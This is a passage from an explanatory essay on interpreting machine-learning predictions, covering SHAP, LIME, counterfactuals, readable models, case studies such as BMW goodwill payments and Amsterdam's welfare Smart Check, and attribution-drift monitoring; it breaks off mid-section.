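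These interviews also partly support the case for measured performance, because the most important factor in continued use was whether the tool kept being right about the clinicians' own patients. The ten clinicians already knew about machine-learning tools and were responding to imagined scenarios, so the study is better evidence of what clinicians expect to find useful than of what helps them.

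Explaining a score is also different from justifying a decision. A hotline worker could tell a parent that past contact with welfare services raised the family's score. The parent could reasonably reply that this is no reason to investigate them now. The worker still has to give a reason for investigating, and an attribution can only help by showing which facts to discuss.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

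*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method behind the Southampton model's explanations. Suppose the maintenance desk has a model for compressors that uses only temperature and pressure. Its average predicted risk of failure is 0.01, but this morning it predicts 0.25 for one compressor. SHAP attributes part of the 0.24 increase to temperature and the rest to pressure.

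To do this, it needs the model's average prediction for every combination of known and unknown readings. With neither reading known, the risk is 0.01. With only temperature known it is 0.05, with only pressure known it is 0.03, and with both it is 0.25. The amount each reading adds depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Temperature adds | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then pressure | 0.04 | 0.20 |
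| Pressure, then temperature | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Neither order is more correct than the other, so the Shapley value takes the average over all possible orders. For feature *i* in a set of features *F*, the formula is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The second bracket is the amount that feature *i* adds to the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, that share is always one half:

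φ(temperature) = ½ × (0.05 − 0.01) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.03) = 0.13

φ(pressure) = ½ × (0.03 − 0.01) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.11

The two attributions add up to 0.24, the full rise from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only Shapley values have this property and two others. The second property is that a missing feature gets no credit. The third is that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

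The attributions don't show how much of the predicted risk comes from the two readings together. Alone, the temperature reading adds 0.04 and the pressure reading adds 0.02. The other 0.18 appears only when the model has both, and SHAP gives each reading half of it. A technician who sees 0.13 and 0.11 might look for two separate problems of similar size, when most of the predicted risk comes from the combination.

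Most models can't run with an input missing, so when only the temperature is "known", the software has to fill in the pressure. To calculate the 0.05, it keeps this compressor's temperature, substitutes pressures from other records, runs the model each time and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses pressures from records with the same temperature. A common shortcut takes them from all records, as if temperature and pressure were independent. If hot compressors almost always run at high pressure, the shortcut will include combinations of high temperature and low pressure that almost never occur, and part of the attribution will depend on the model's predictions for them.

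The baseline is the model's average prediction over a reference set that the developers choose. If they chose only cases that set off alerts, with an average predicted risk of 0.14, the attributions for the same compressor would add up to 0.11 instead of 0.24. They would explain why it is riskier than other compressors with alerts, which could help a technician decide what to inspect first. With the whole fleet as the reference set, they explain why it is riskier than a typical compressor. The display should name the reference set, because the technician can't work it out from the numbers.

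*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a patient will need admission, using 23 features available when the patient arrives at one of three Mayo Clinic emergency departments. The model had an AUC of 0.870 on 183,789 visits from 2024. It gave one patient, aged 79 and short of breath, an 85% probability of admission, and the chart explaining the prediction listed an oxygen saturation of 89% as one of the main reasons. A nurse who saw this could check whether the sensor had slipped off the patient's finger.

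Brown and colleagues suggest showing these charts to clinicians as a "head-up display", but they didn't test whether clinicians understood or trusted them. One of their examples suggests that this needs testing. For a 97-year-old patient, they list an "elevated" respiratory rate of 16 breaths a minute among the main reasons for predicting admission, although the median for patients sent home that year was 18. SHAP had shown only that a rate of 16 raised this patient's prediction, given the other values, and it was the researchers who interpreted the rate as elevated.

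SHAP also can't show that a prediction is too high. Before Brown and colleagues recalibrated the model, it consistently overestimated the probability of admission. The attributions for such a prediction would still add up exactly to the overestimate.

### LIME, counterfactuals and similar cases

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, has a purpose similar to SHAP's. It estimates which features most affect the model's output for cases like the one being explained. It creates many variations of that case by randomly removing features, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the variations most like the original. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, usually with a limited number of features so that people can read it, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation.

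In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-back posts contained the same quirk, so the accuracy figure didn't reveal the problem, but any reader could see it in the explanation. However, the fault was in the whole model, so an organisation would want to find it before any operator used the model.

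LIME's weights don't have to add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that weighting the variations in a particular way makes the linear fit produce Shapley values, and they called this method Kernel SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's output changes in a complicated way even among very similar cases, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a rejected loan applicant who has an income of £30,000 and learns that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that leads to the other output. Often several changes would work,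 and the smallest may be useless to an applicant who can't make it. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that offering several explanations may be more helpful.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes explaining a decision by describing a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. It is mainly about the people affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a different result next time. Operators can also use counterfactuals to find out whether a doubtful input matters. Suppose a technician knows that a temperature sensor reads about three degrees too high. If the alert would disappear with a reading two degrees lower, the technician should check the sensor before doing anything else. If it would take a drop of 30 degrees, the sensor error makes no difference. But the counterfactual describes only the model's output,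 so pointing a fan at the compressor might cancel the alert without fixing the fault.

An operator may also want to know what happened in similar cases. Similar-case explanations show the closest matches from past records. If four of the five most similar compressors turned out to have a worn valve, the technician can check the valve first. The usefulness of the matches depends on how the software measures similarity. Unless it does so in the same way as the model, the matches may have little to do with how the model reached its score. The clinicians who spoke to Tonekaboni and colleagues also pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways. They thought similar cases could help with a difficult diagnosis but were less suitable for intensive care or an emergency department, where time is short.

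### The Porto metro compressor

*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explains faults in the unit that supplies compressed air on Porto's metro trains. Sensors record 16 signals every second, including pressures, oil temperature and motor current. The system turns these signals into hundreds of features by calculating averages, variation and frequency patterns over several time windows. A forest of 50 decision trees then classifies the unit as healthy or as having one of three faults.

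The explanations come from the trees, not from SHAP. Each tree produces its output by comparing features with thresholds in sequence. The software collects the features that exceeded their thresholds, counts how often each one appears and puts the five most frequent into a sentence template. It leaves out features that mattered because they were low, which is surprising in a system meant to detect air leaks, since a leak may lower the pressure.

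Machine-learning experts see the decision paths and entries such as a frequency measure of tank pressure over a time window, while maintenance experts get a text about the sensors. In one example, the text lists an abnormal pressure-sensor pattern lasting more than 30 minutes and unusual airflow lasting more than two minutes, then gives the diagnosis, an air leak in the air dryer. A dashboard shows the current values beside plots of normal and abnormal behaviour. Maintenance experts can check this information at the train with a gauge.

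García-Méndez and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.62%, but this is very weak evidence of how well the system would predict a new fault. Their data contain only three faults, and they sampled only from around those events. To test for early warning, they also labelled the two hours before each fault as failure, but those hours make up only about 9% of the failure samples. The rest come from periods when the fault was already under way.

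The test also gave the model help that it wouldn't have in a depot. After classifying each sample, the model received the correct answer and learned from it before classifying the next one. On a real train, nobody would know the correct answer until a technician had found the leak. With about 12,000 samples in time order and three faults, a rule that repeated the previous correct answer would be wrong only six times, once at the start and once at the end of each fault. Its accuracy would be about 99.95%, higher than the model's.

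García-Méndez and colleagues expect the explanations to speed up diagnosis and increase confidence in the system. They didn't test this with maintenance staff, and they leave data on productivity to future work. The system is a good example of how to write different explanations for different readers, but the paper provides no evidence that they help technicians make better repairs.

### Goodwill payments at BMW

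A project at BMW went further and consulted the people who would use the explanations. When a car breaks down outside its warranty, a dealer can ask the manufacturer to pay some of the repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) report in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* that fixed rules could settle only about half of 688,879 such requests, leaving 339,391 for human assessors. BMW's model, trained on assessors' past decisions, recommends what share of the costs to pay, in steps of 10%. Staff were reluctant to use the model because it was complex, so Haas and colleagues added explanations.

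In the planned arrangement, the assessor and the model reach their decisions independently. If they disagree, the assessor can read an explanation and decide whether to change their mind. Explanations fit this arrangement well because the assessor forms an opinion before seeing the model's output and has a specific disagreement to resolve.

To choose a type of explanation, Haas and colleagues asked 36 people involved in goodwill decisions in one national market to rate the usefulness of feature attributions, rules, similar or typical cases, and counterfactuals. They concluded that attributions for individual decisions were the most promising. However, the strongest support for attributions came from the IT and business specialists, whose median answer was "strongly agree". Among the 16 assessors, who would use the explanations in their daily work, the median answer was "agree" for every type.

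Haas and colleagues then used Kernel SHAP to calculate the attributions. With 26 features, an exact calculation would need about 67 million combinations, so the software ran the model on a sample of 3,000 and took up to 25 seconds per explanation. That is fast enough for a request that waits in a queue but would be far too slow for a controller watching an aircraft land.

Haas and colleagues tested whether small changes to a request, such as adding 100 to the mileage or a month to the car's age, would alter its explanation. Across 100 requests, the recommendation almost never changed. The top two features changed in 4% of cases for labour costs and in none for parts, but the top five changed in 47% of cases for labour and 53% for parts. They considered this stable enough, and it would be if assessors saw only two reasons. But the text display could include about four features in favour of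 payment and four against, so two assessors with nearly identical requests might well read different lists.

They also tested faithfulness by replacing the most important features with random values, one after another. The model's error rose sharply after the first replacement and then more slowly, as it should if the ranking is right. This supports the order of the features but doesn't check the size of each attribution.

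In a second survey, 23 people compared four ways of presenting the results. Assessors preferred a text that set the reasons for paying beside the reasons against and compared the recommendation with the dealer's request. Text may also be easier to pass on to a customer than a chart. The median respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would lead them to follow the recommendation, and would help them work faster.

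None of these results shows that assessors made better decisions. Haas and colleagues point out that goodwill requests have no correct answer to compare a decision with, since nobody can observe how a customer would have reacted to a different offer. The model's accuracy therefore measures only how closely it matches assessors' past decisions. When an assessor changes a decision after reading the explanation, BMW can't tell whether the explanation led the assessor to correct a mistake or to abandon a good judgement, and the assessor might report greater trust in either case.

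## The case for models that can be read directly

At BMW, one program recommends a payment and a second program runs it thousands of times to explain the recommendation. The second program would be unnecessary if people could read the first. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, instead of trying to explain models that nobody can follow. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has built readable models for medicine, criminal justice and electricity networks.

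### Rudin's argument

Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates a black box. If the imitation matched the black box in every case, the organisation could use the imitation and discard the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the operator can't tell which. Babic and colleagues start from the same point and conclude that doctors should do without explanations, whereas Rudin concludes that they should have a model they can read directly.

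The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's linear models. It is weaker against SHAP, because nobody could use SHAP's attributions for one compressor to score the next, so even a perfectly correct attribution would not make the model unnecessary. Rudin also argues that a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful, and this does apply to SHAP. The compressor's attributions, for example, did not show the effect of the two readings together.

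Rudin also argues that operators need to know what a model leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for that separately, and she suspects that many don't know this. A readable model would make the omission obvious.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and staff make typing errors when they enter them. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. With five factors, about 5% would. This is an argument for using few inputs rather than for readability, because a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

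Some black boxes are unreadable only because their owners keep them secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if the company published it. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurately readable models perform the same task. A railway or hospital could ask for that comparison in a tender without waiting for a law.

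### Points tables, trees and additive models

A points table gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a predicted risk. Rudin reproduces one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Prior arrests add at most two points, a prior arrest under a local ordinance adds one, and being 18 to 24 at release adds one. Being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. A score of 1 corresponds to 50.0%, and the maximum of 4 to 95.3%.

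Doctors have written tables like this by hand for decades, but an algorithm chose these lines and points from data. One way to do so is to look for the table that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of lines

Here λ is the penalty for each extra line. If λ is 0.01, a line is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best table is a hard computing problem because the points must be whole numbers. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression is much easier, but Rudin says it tends to produce less accurate tables.

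A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the door-motor current is above 6 amps, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A tree that asks at most three questions has up to eight end points, and someone can check them all in a few minutes. A tree that asks up to ten can have 1,024. An operator could still follow the path for one train, but nobody would check the whole tree. A tree's output also changes abruptly at each threshold, so motors at 5.9 and 6.1 amps might get very different risk estimates.

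A rule list is even simpler than a tree. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. She reports that it was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Additive models can use more inputs and respond to them more gradually. The explainable boosting machine is a common type. As *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) explains, it divides each input's range into bins, gives each bin a fixed contribution and adds the contributions together. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the total is usually in log-odds, which convert to a risk as follows:

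risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

An invented model for the maintenance desk might score a train like this:

| Input | Reading | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −4.6 |
| Door-motor current | High | +2.0 |
| Age of door mechanism | Over eight years | +0.7 |
| Outdoor temperature | Mild | −0.3 |
| Total | | −2.2 |

A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. Suppose the high current was measured on the old motor, and the technician knows that the new one draws a normal current, which contributes −0.4. The total then drops to −4.6 and the risk to about 1%. The technician can work this out from the table alone, and the result is exactly what the model would give with the new reading.

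The contributions are harder to read than they look because they are in log-odds rather than percentages. Adding 2.0 raises a 1% risk to about 7%, but a 50% risk to 88%. The software could convert the contributions to percentages, but it would then have to show the technician how each reading's effect depends on all the others.

A simple additive model also can't represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs. In the SHAP example, the compressor's risk was 25% with both readings known, but adding their separate effects in log-odds gives only about 14%. Developers can include a grid of contributions for a pair of inputs, which people can still read, but a model with 15 inputs has 105 possible pairs.

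### Asthma and pneumonia

London's example of the pneumonia network, which predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma, is also the best-known argument for additive models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an additive model of pneumonia risk that contained the same pattern in a form doctors could see.

As with the network, the cause was that patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to choose which patients could safely go home, it might have sent home the kind of patients who had survived only because they stayed in hospital.

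Testing the model on held-back records would not have revealed the problem. The same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way, so the asthma contribution would have made the model look more accurate. Running the model silently, without showing doctors its predictions, would not have revealed it either, as long as doctors kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care.

In an additive model, developers can set asthma's contribution to zero or to a value that doctors consider safe. If they instead remove asthma from the data and retrain the model, another input, such as an inhaler prescription, may reproduce the same pattern. Doctors noticed asthma's contribution because they already knew which direction it should go in, but readers will miss any misleading pattern that looks plausible.

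### Does readability cost accuracy?

London objects to simpler models because a less accurate one leaves some patients undiagnosed. Rudin replies that the supposed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is often a myth. Her claim applies to structured data, which fits in a table whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of previous failures. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York City, where some of the cable records went back to the 1890s, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct errors in the data and false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

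That account covers one project and comes from someone who took part in it. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes, and ranked many models from most to least readable. Among the readable models, the less readable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among the black boxes, there was almost no correlation (−0.05), although it was 0.2 when they counted only models whose settings they had tuned.

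A very simple model may therefore be less accurate than a more elaborate readable one, but a black box may be no more accurate than the elaborate one. Obster and colleagues report that readable boosting models, close relatives of the explainable boosting machine, often beat the black boxes. Their test was fairly easy, though, because they chose the test days at random from each year, so the models mostly had to fill gaps between days in the training data. A city planning for next summer would need evidence that the models can also forecast.

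*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in a single number between 0 and 1. The strongest black box was XGBoost, which adds together the outputs of many decision trees. The paper also tests two readable models, a logistic regression and a single decision tree. On five datasets, the better of these two scored between 0.015 and 0.042 below XGBoost, and on the other two datasets it scored 0.098 and 0.190 below. The choice of readable model also mattered, since on one dataset the regression scored 0.358 and the tree 0.932.

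The paper's own method is a neural network designed so that people can interpret its internal features. On six datasets it either slightly beat XGBoost or trailed it by no more than 0.020, and on the seventh it trailed by 0.064. The paper classes the method as fully interpretable, but a technician would probably find it much harder to follow than a points table.

That comparison doesn't include an explainable boosting machine. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that these models consistently perform about as well as XGBoost, but it relies on a benchmark in the documentation of the software package that supplies them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula were the two best types at predicting quantities. Methods designed to keep a model small took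 significantly longer to train.

The results suggest that, on tabular data, using a readable model instead of a black box often lowers accuracy a little and occasionally a lot. A team can measure the loss by training both kinds of model on its own records. If the maintenance desk's readable model caught 78 of its 100 failures and a black box caught 80, the desk could decide whether easier checking was worth missing two more breakdowns in 50 days.

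The claim fails for images, text and raw signals, where individual inputs mean nothing to people. A points table for the pixels of an X-ray would be unreadable and inaccurate. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some readability into them. Obster and colleagues say their results don't extend to such data.

Sensor data fall somewhere in between. Developers could fit a readable model to the averages and frequency measures that the Porto system calculates, but a short table listing "frequency measure of tank pressure" would not help a technician.

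### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam used an explainable boosting machine to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and in more than half of investigations they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and analysed the city's test results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how officials and welfare recipients argued over the project.

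The model, called Smart Check, used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. It recommended investigation when the score was above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so such cases were far more common in the training data than among beneficiaries as a whole.

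Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The third row suggests that the model treated Dutch applicants worse, while the other three suggest the opposite. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, improving one of these measures generally makes another worse. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

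The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

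To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse for the other cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the correction widened a gap the city had not looked at, between full-time parents and other applicants.

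A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project from the start. It persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, and in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. That objection would apply just as much to a model that was easy to follow and correct.

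The city went ahead. In *Researchworthiness*, a public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, the city said that the model could select applications to investigate better than a member of staff, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications in a live pilot in mid-2023. Its main effect was to increase the number of investigations, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

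The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Chance may explain part of this. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean about 98 women, and chance could well explain a difference of 18. But the results didn't rule out discrimination, and the project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

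In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, even though the city had found in its analysis that they were biased too.

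Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and nobody could have found it by reading the model, since none of the 15 inputs was nationality or gender. The city had to count errors in each group to find it, as it would have with a black box.

Readability let critics argue about particular inputs, and it let journalists make up an applicant and see how the model scored them. But to judge a model, readers need some idea of what a correct one would look like. Doctors knew that asthma should raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, but nobody knows how much a second address should count towards an investigation.

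### Readable by design, but tested on whom?

In *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process*, Zhu, Ebel and colleagues describe a system that helps engineers decide what to do with damaged gas turbine parts. When the repair manual doesn't cover a defect, a decision tree recommends using the part as it is, reworking it or scrapping it. The developers interviewed practitioners, who needed, among other things, to understand the reasoning behind each result. The paper says this requirement is "considered fulfilled" by the model's design.

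They also measured the system's F1 score, which was 88.5%, and how quickly it responded under different loads. But they report no test of whether engineers understood its recommendations, and they don't say how large the tree is. A tree with eight end points and one with 1,024 would both meet their requirement.

Even an engineer who followed the tree correctly could misread the result. Mistakenly keeping a bad part could destroy a turbine, so the software applies a cautious rule to the tree's output. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the tree gives a 40% probability that the part is usable, 22% that it needs rework and 38% that it is scrap. The software chooses the most serious option with a probability above 30%, so it recommends scrapping the part. An engineer who looked only at the tree would expect a recommendation to use it. The rule is sensible, and it reduced the share of overly optimistic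 recommendations from 8.0% to 5.0%, but engineers have to know about it.

Researchers comparing readable models often have to judge readability by a model's form. Obster and colleagues ranked models for readability by type and then by number of parameters. They suggest testing whether experts interpret the models correctly, and warn that practitioners may need statistical or mathematical training to do so. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) counts a model's components to estimate the work of auditing it, and acknowledges that timing people making decisions would give a better comparison. Tests with people matter because, in one experiment, readable models did not help people catch errors.

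Zhu and colleagues could give engineers who already use the system the tree and a dozen defects, then ask them what the software will recommend for each defect and which measurement would change that recommendation. If most of the engineers got the 38% case wrong, the developers would know to put the cautious rule on the screen.

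## The case for giving explanations to the monitoring team

An engineer deciding what to do with one damaged turbine part has little reason to study how the software makes its recommendations. Someone reviewing 500 recommendations together would soon notice that the software recommends scrapping some parts that its own decision tree rates as most likely usable, and could trace the pattern to the cautious rule. People who hold the fourth view think explanations are most useful to this reviewer. A monitoring team sees many cases, knows how to test an explanation, and can repair or withdraw the model. Operators then work with a model that specialists have examined, and may never see an attribution.

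*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2020), a study based on interviews with people in organisations that used machine learning, found that most of the explanation methods in use served engineers debugging a model rather than the people the model affected. The study is now six years old, and it shows who used explanations, not who gained most from them. Engineers may have been the main users because they already had the tools. Monitoring has since become a commercial use for explanations. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) notes that both Amazon and Google offer services that track attributions over time.

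One argument for giving explanations to the monitoring team is that many faults affect the whole model. In Allegheny County, a hotline worker who distrusted a score could correct one family's case, but only someone with access to the database queries could stop the zeros from affecting the next family's score. The same is true of the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting".

A misleading explanation also does less damage when a specialist receives it. If an attribution links a high predicted risk to the door-motor current, an analyst can change that input, run the model again and see whether the risk falls. If the attribution is wrong, the analyst loses an hour, but a technician with a train waiting may replace a working motor because of it.

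Giving explanations to the monitoring team also has drawbacks. Specialists in machine learning often know little about the work the model supports, and doctors were the ones who saw that asthma should not lower a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. A monitoring team therefore needs operators to help it interpret the explanations. The team also works too slowly to help the technician who fitted a new motor last night, but it can notice that alerts are often false just after a repair and have the repair log added to the model's inputs.

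### How attribution monitoring works

Attribution drift is a change over time in how much each feature contributes to a model's outputs. To look for it, the maintenance desk's monitoring team would first calculate SHAP attributions for a sample of the training data and average them for each feature, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises the predicted risk by five points for half the trains and lowers it by five for the other half would average zero, as if it had no effect.

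The averages give the team a ranking of features. Each week, the team repeats the calculation on live cases and compares the new ranking with the old one. A sample is enough, so even a slow method is practical. At BMW's 25 seconds per explanation, 300 cases would take about two hours. The main advantage is that the team doesn't need to know outcomes, so a bank that must wait years to learn which borrowers default can compare attributions the same day.

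Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how Amazon's service makes the comparison. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that developers of search engines use to judge whether the best results come first:

NDCG = [ Σ *a*(*f′ᵢ*) / log₂(*i* + 1) ] / [ Σ *a*(*fᵢ*) / log₂(*i* + 1) ]

Here *fᵢ* is the feature in position *i* of the training ranking, *f′ᵢ* is the feature in position *i* of the live ranking, and *a* is a feature's attribution in the training data. Both sums cover every position. The divisor increases down the list, so the top positions count most. The score is 1 when the two rankings match, and the service raises an alert when the score drops below 0.9.

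Suppose the desk's model uses three features, with training attributions of 0.5 for door-motor current, 0.3 for the age of the mechanism and 0.2 for outdoor temperature. The divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the bottom line is 0.5 + 0.189 + 0.1 = 0.789. The score then depends on the live order:

| Live order | Top line | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, age, temperature | 0.789 | 1.00 | No |
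| Current, temperature, age | 0.776 | 0.98 | No |
| Age, current, temperature | 0.715 | 0.91 | No |
| Temperature, age, current | 0.639 | 0.81 | Yes |

The most important feature can therefore fall to second place without setting off an alert. A much larger change can also go undetected, because the live attributions affect the score only through their order. If the current's attribution rose to 0.9 and the other two fell to 0.06 and 0.04, the model would depend almost entirely on one sensor, but the score would still be exactly 1. Amazon's service can track each feature's attribution separately, and a team that relies on the ranking alone would be wise to turn this on.

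NDCG works best when a feature that hardly mattered in training becomes the top-ranked feature in live data. Suppose the model has a fourth input, humidity, with a training attribution close to zero. If a broken sensor moves humidity to the top of the live ranking and the other three features each drop one place, the score falls to about 0.70. The alert also includes the feature's name, so the team knows which sensor feed to check first.

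Simpler checks would often find the same fault. Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a lender that trained a model on applications that always stated the applicant's age, then made the question optional. The service detected the change from the input data, without attributions. Attributions are more valuable when a model has hundreds of inputs and many of them change at once, since they indicate which changes affect the predictions most.

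### Comparing whole distributions

A ranking of averages leaves out a lot of information. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the full distribution of each feature's attributions in old and new data, and calls any difference between the two an explanation shift.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear model with independent features, in which a feature's attribution is

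attribution = coefficient × (reading − average reading)

If the model ignores a feature, the feature's coefficient is zero, so its attribution stays at zero even when its values change. For example, if the railway renumbered its fleet, a monitor that tracked every input would raise an alarm about the train numbers, but one that tracked attributions would not, provided that the model did not use those numbers.

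Attributions can also reveal changes that a team would miss by checking inputs one at a time. Mougan and colleagues simulated two readings that each averaged zero and were unrelated in the old data, then trained a model to predict their product. In the new data, the readings had a correlation of 0.2, but the distribution of each reading was unchanged.

If a model has learned the product of the two readings exactly, SHAP assigns half of the product to each reading. The product averages 0 when the readings are unrelated and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.2, so each reading's average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. With 50,000 simulated cases in each set, a standard test for differences between distributions showed no sign of a change in either input (*p* = 0.33 and 0.60), but gave *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both attributions.

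This result is less impressive than it looks. The average prediction also rises from 0 to 0.2, so the many teams that already track their model's predictions could have noticed the shift without attributions. The true formula was the same in both datasets, so there is no obvious reason for the model to have become less accurate. And with 50,000 cases, even a trivial difference can produce a tiny *p*-value. Nigenda and colleagues deal with this problem in their tests of input data by checking whether a difference exceeds a threshold the team chose in advance. A test for explanation shift would need a similar threshold before a busy team could use it.

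In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) develops the idea further and applies it to fairness. A second model predicts a person's social group from the first model's attributions for that person. An AUC close to 0.5 means the predictions are little better than chance, which Mougan Navarro takes as evidence that the first model treats the groups equally. A monitoring team can run this test before any outcomes arrive, but the test doesn't measure mistakes, so Amsterdam could not have used it to find out which applicants its model wrongly flagged.

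### Estimating the damage

When attributions change, the team still doesn't know whether the model has become less accurate. Decker and colleagues point out that nobody has established when attribution monitoring reliably detects a loss of performance. Their method, explanatory performance estimation (XPE), estimates the loss and divides it among the features that have changed.

XPE first uses a technique called optimal transport to pair live cases with earlier ones whose outcomes are known. This makes the total difference between partners as small as possible while drawing evenly on all the earlier cases. If a hot summer adds two amps to every door-motor reading, a train that now reads 8 amps is paired with an earlier train that read 6, because the earlier 8-amp trains are needed as matches for those that now read 10.

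The next step is to assume that each live train will have the same outcome as its partner. XPE then swaps the partner's readings into the live case, one combination at a time, and records how the model's error changes. If the partner didn't fail, any risk that the model predicts counts as error:

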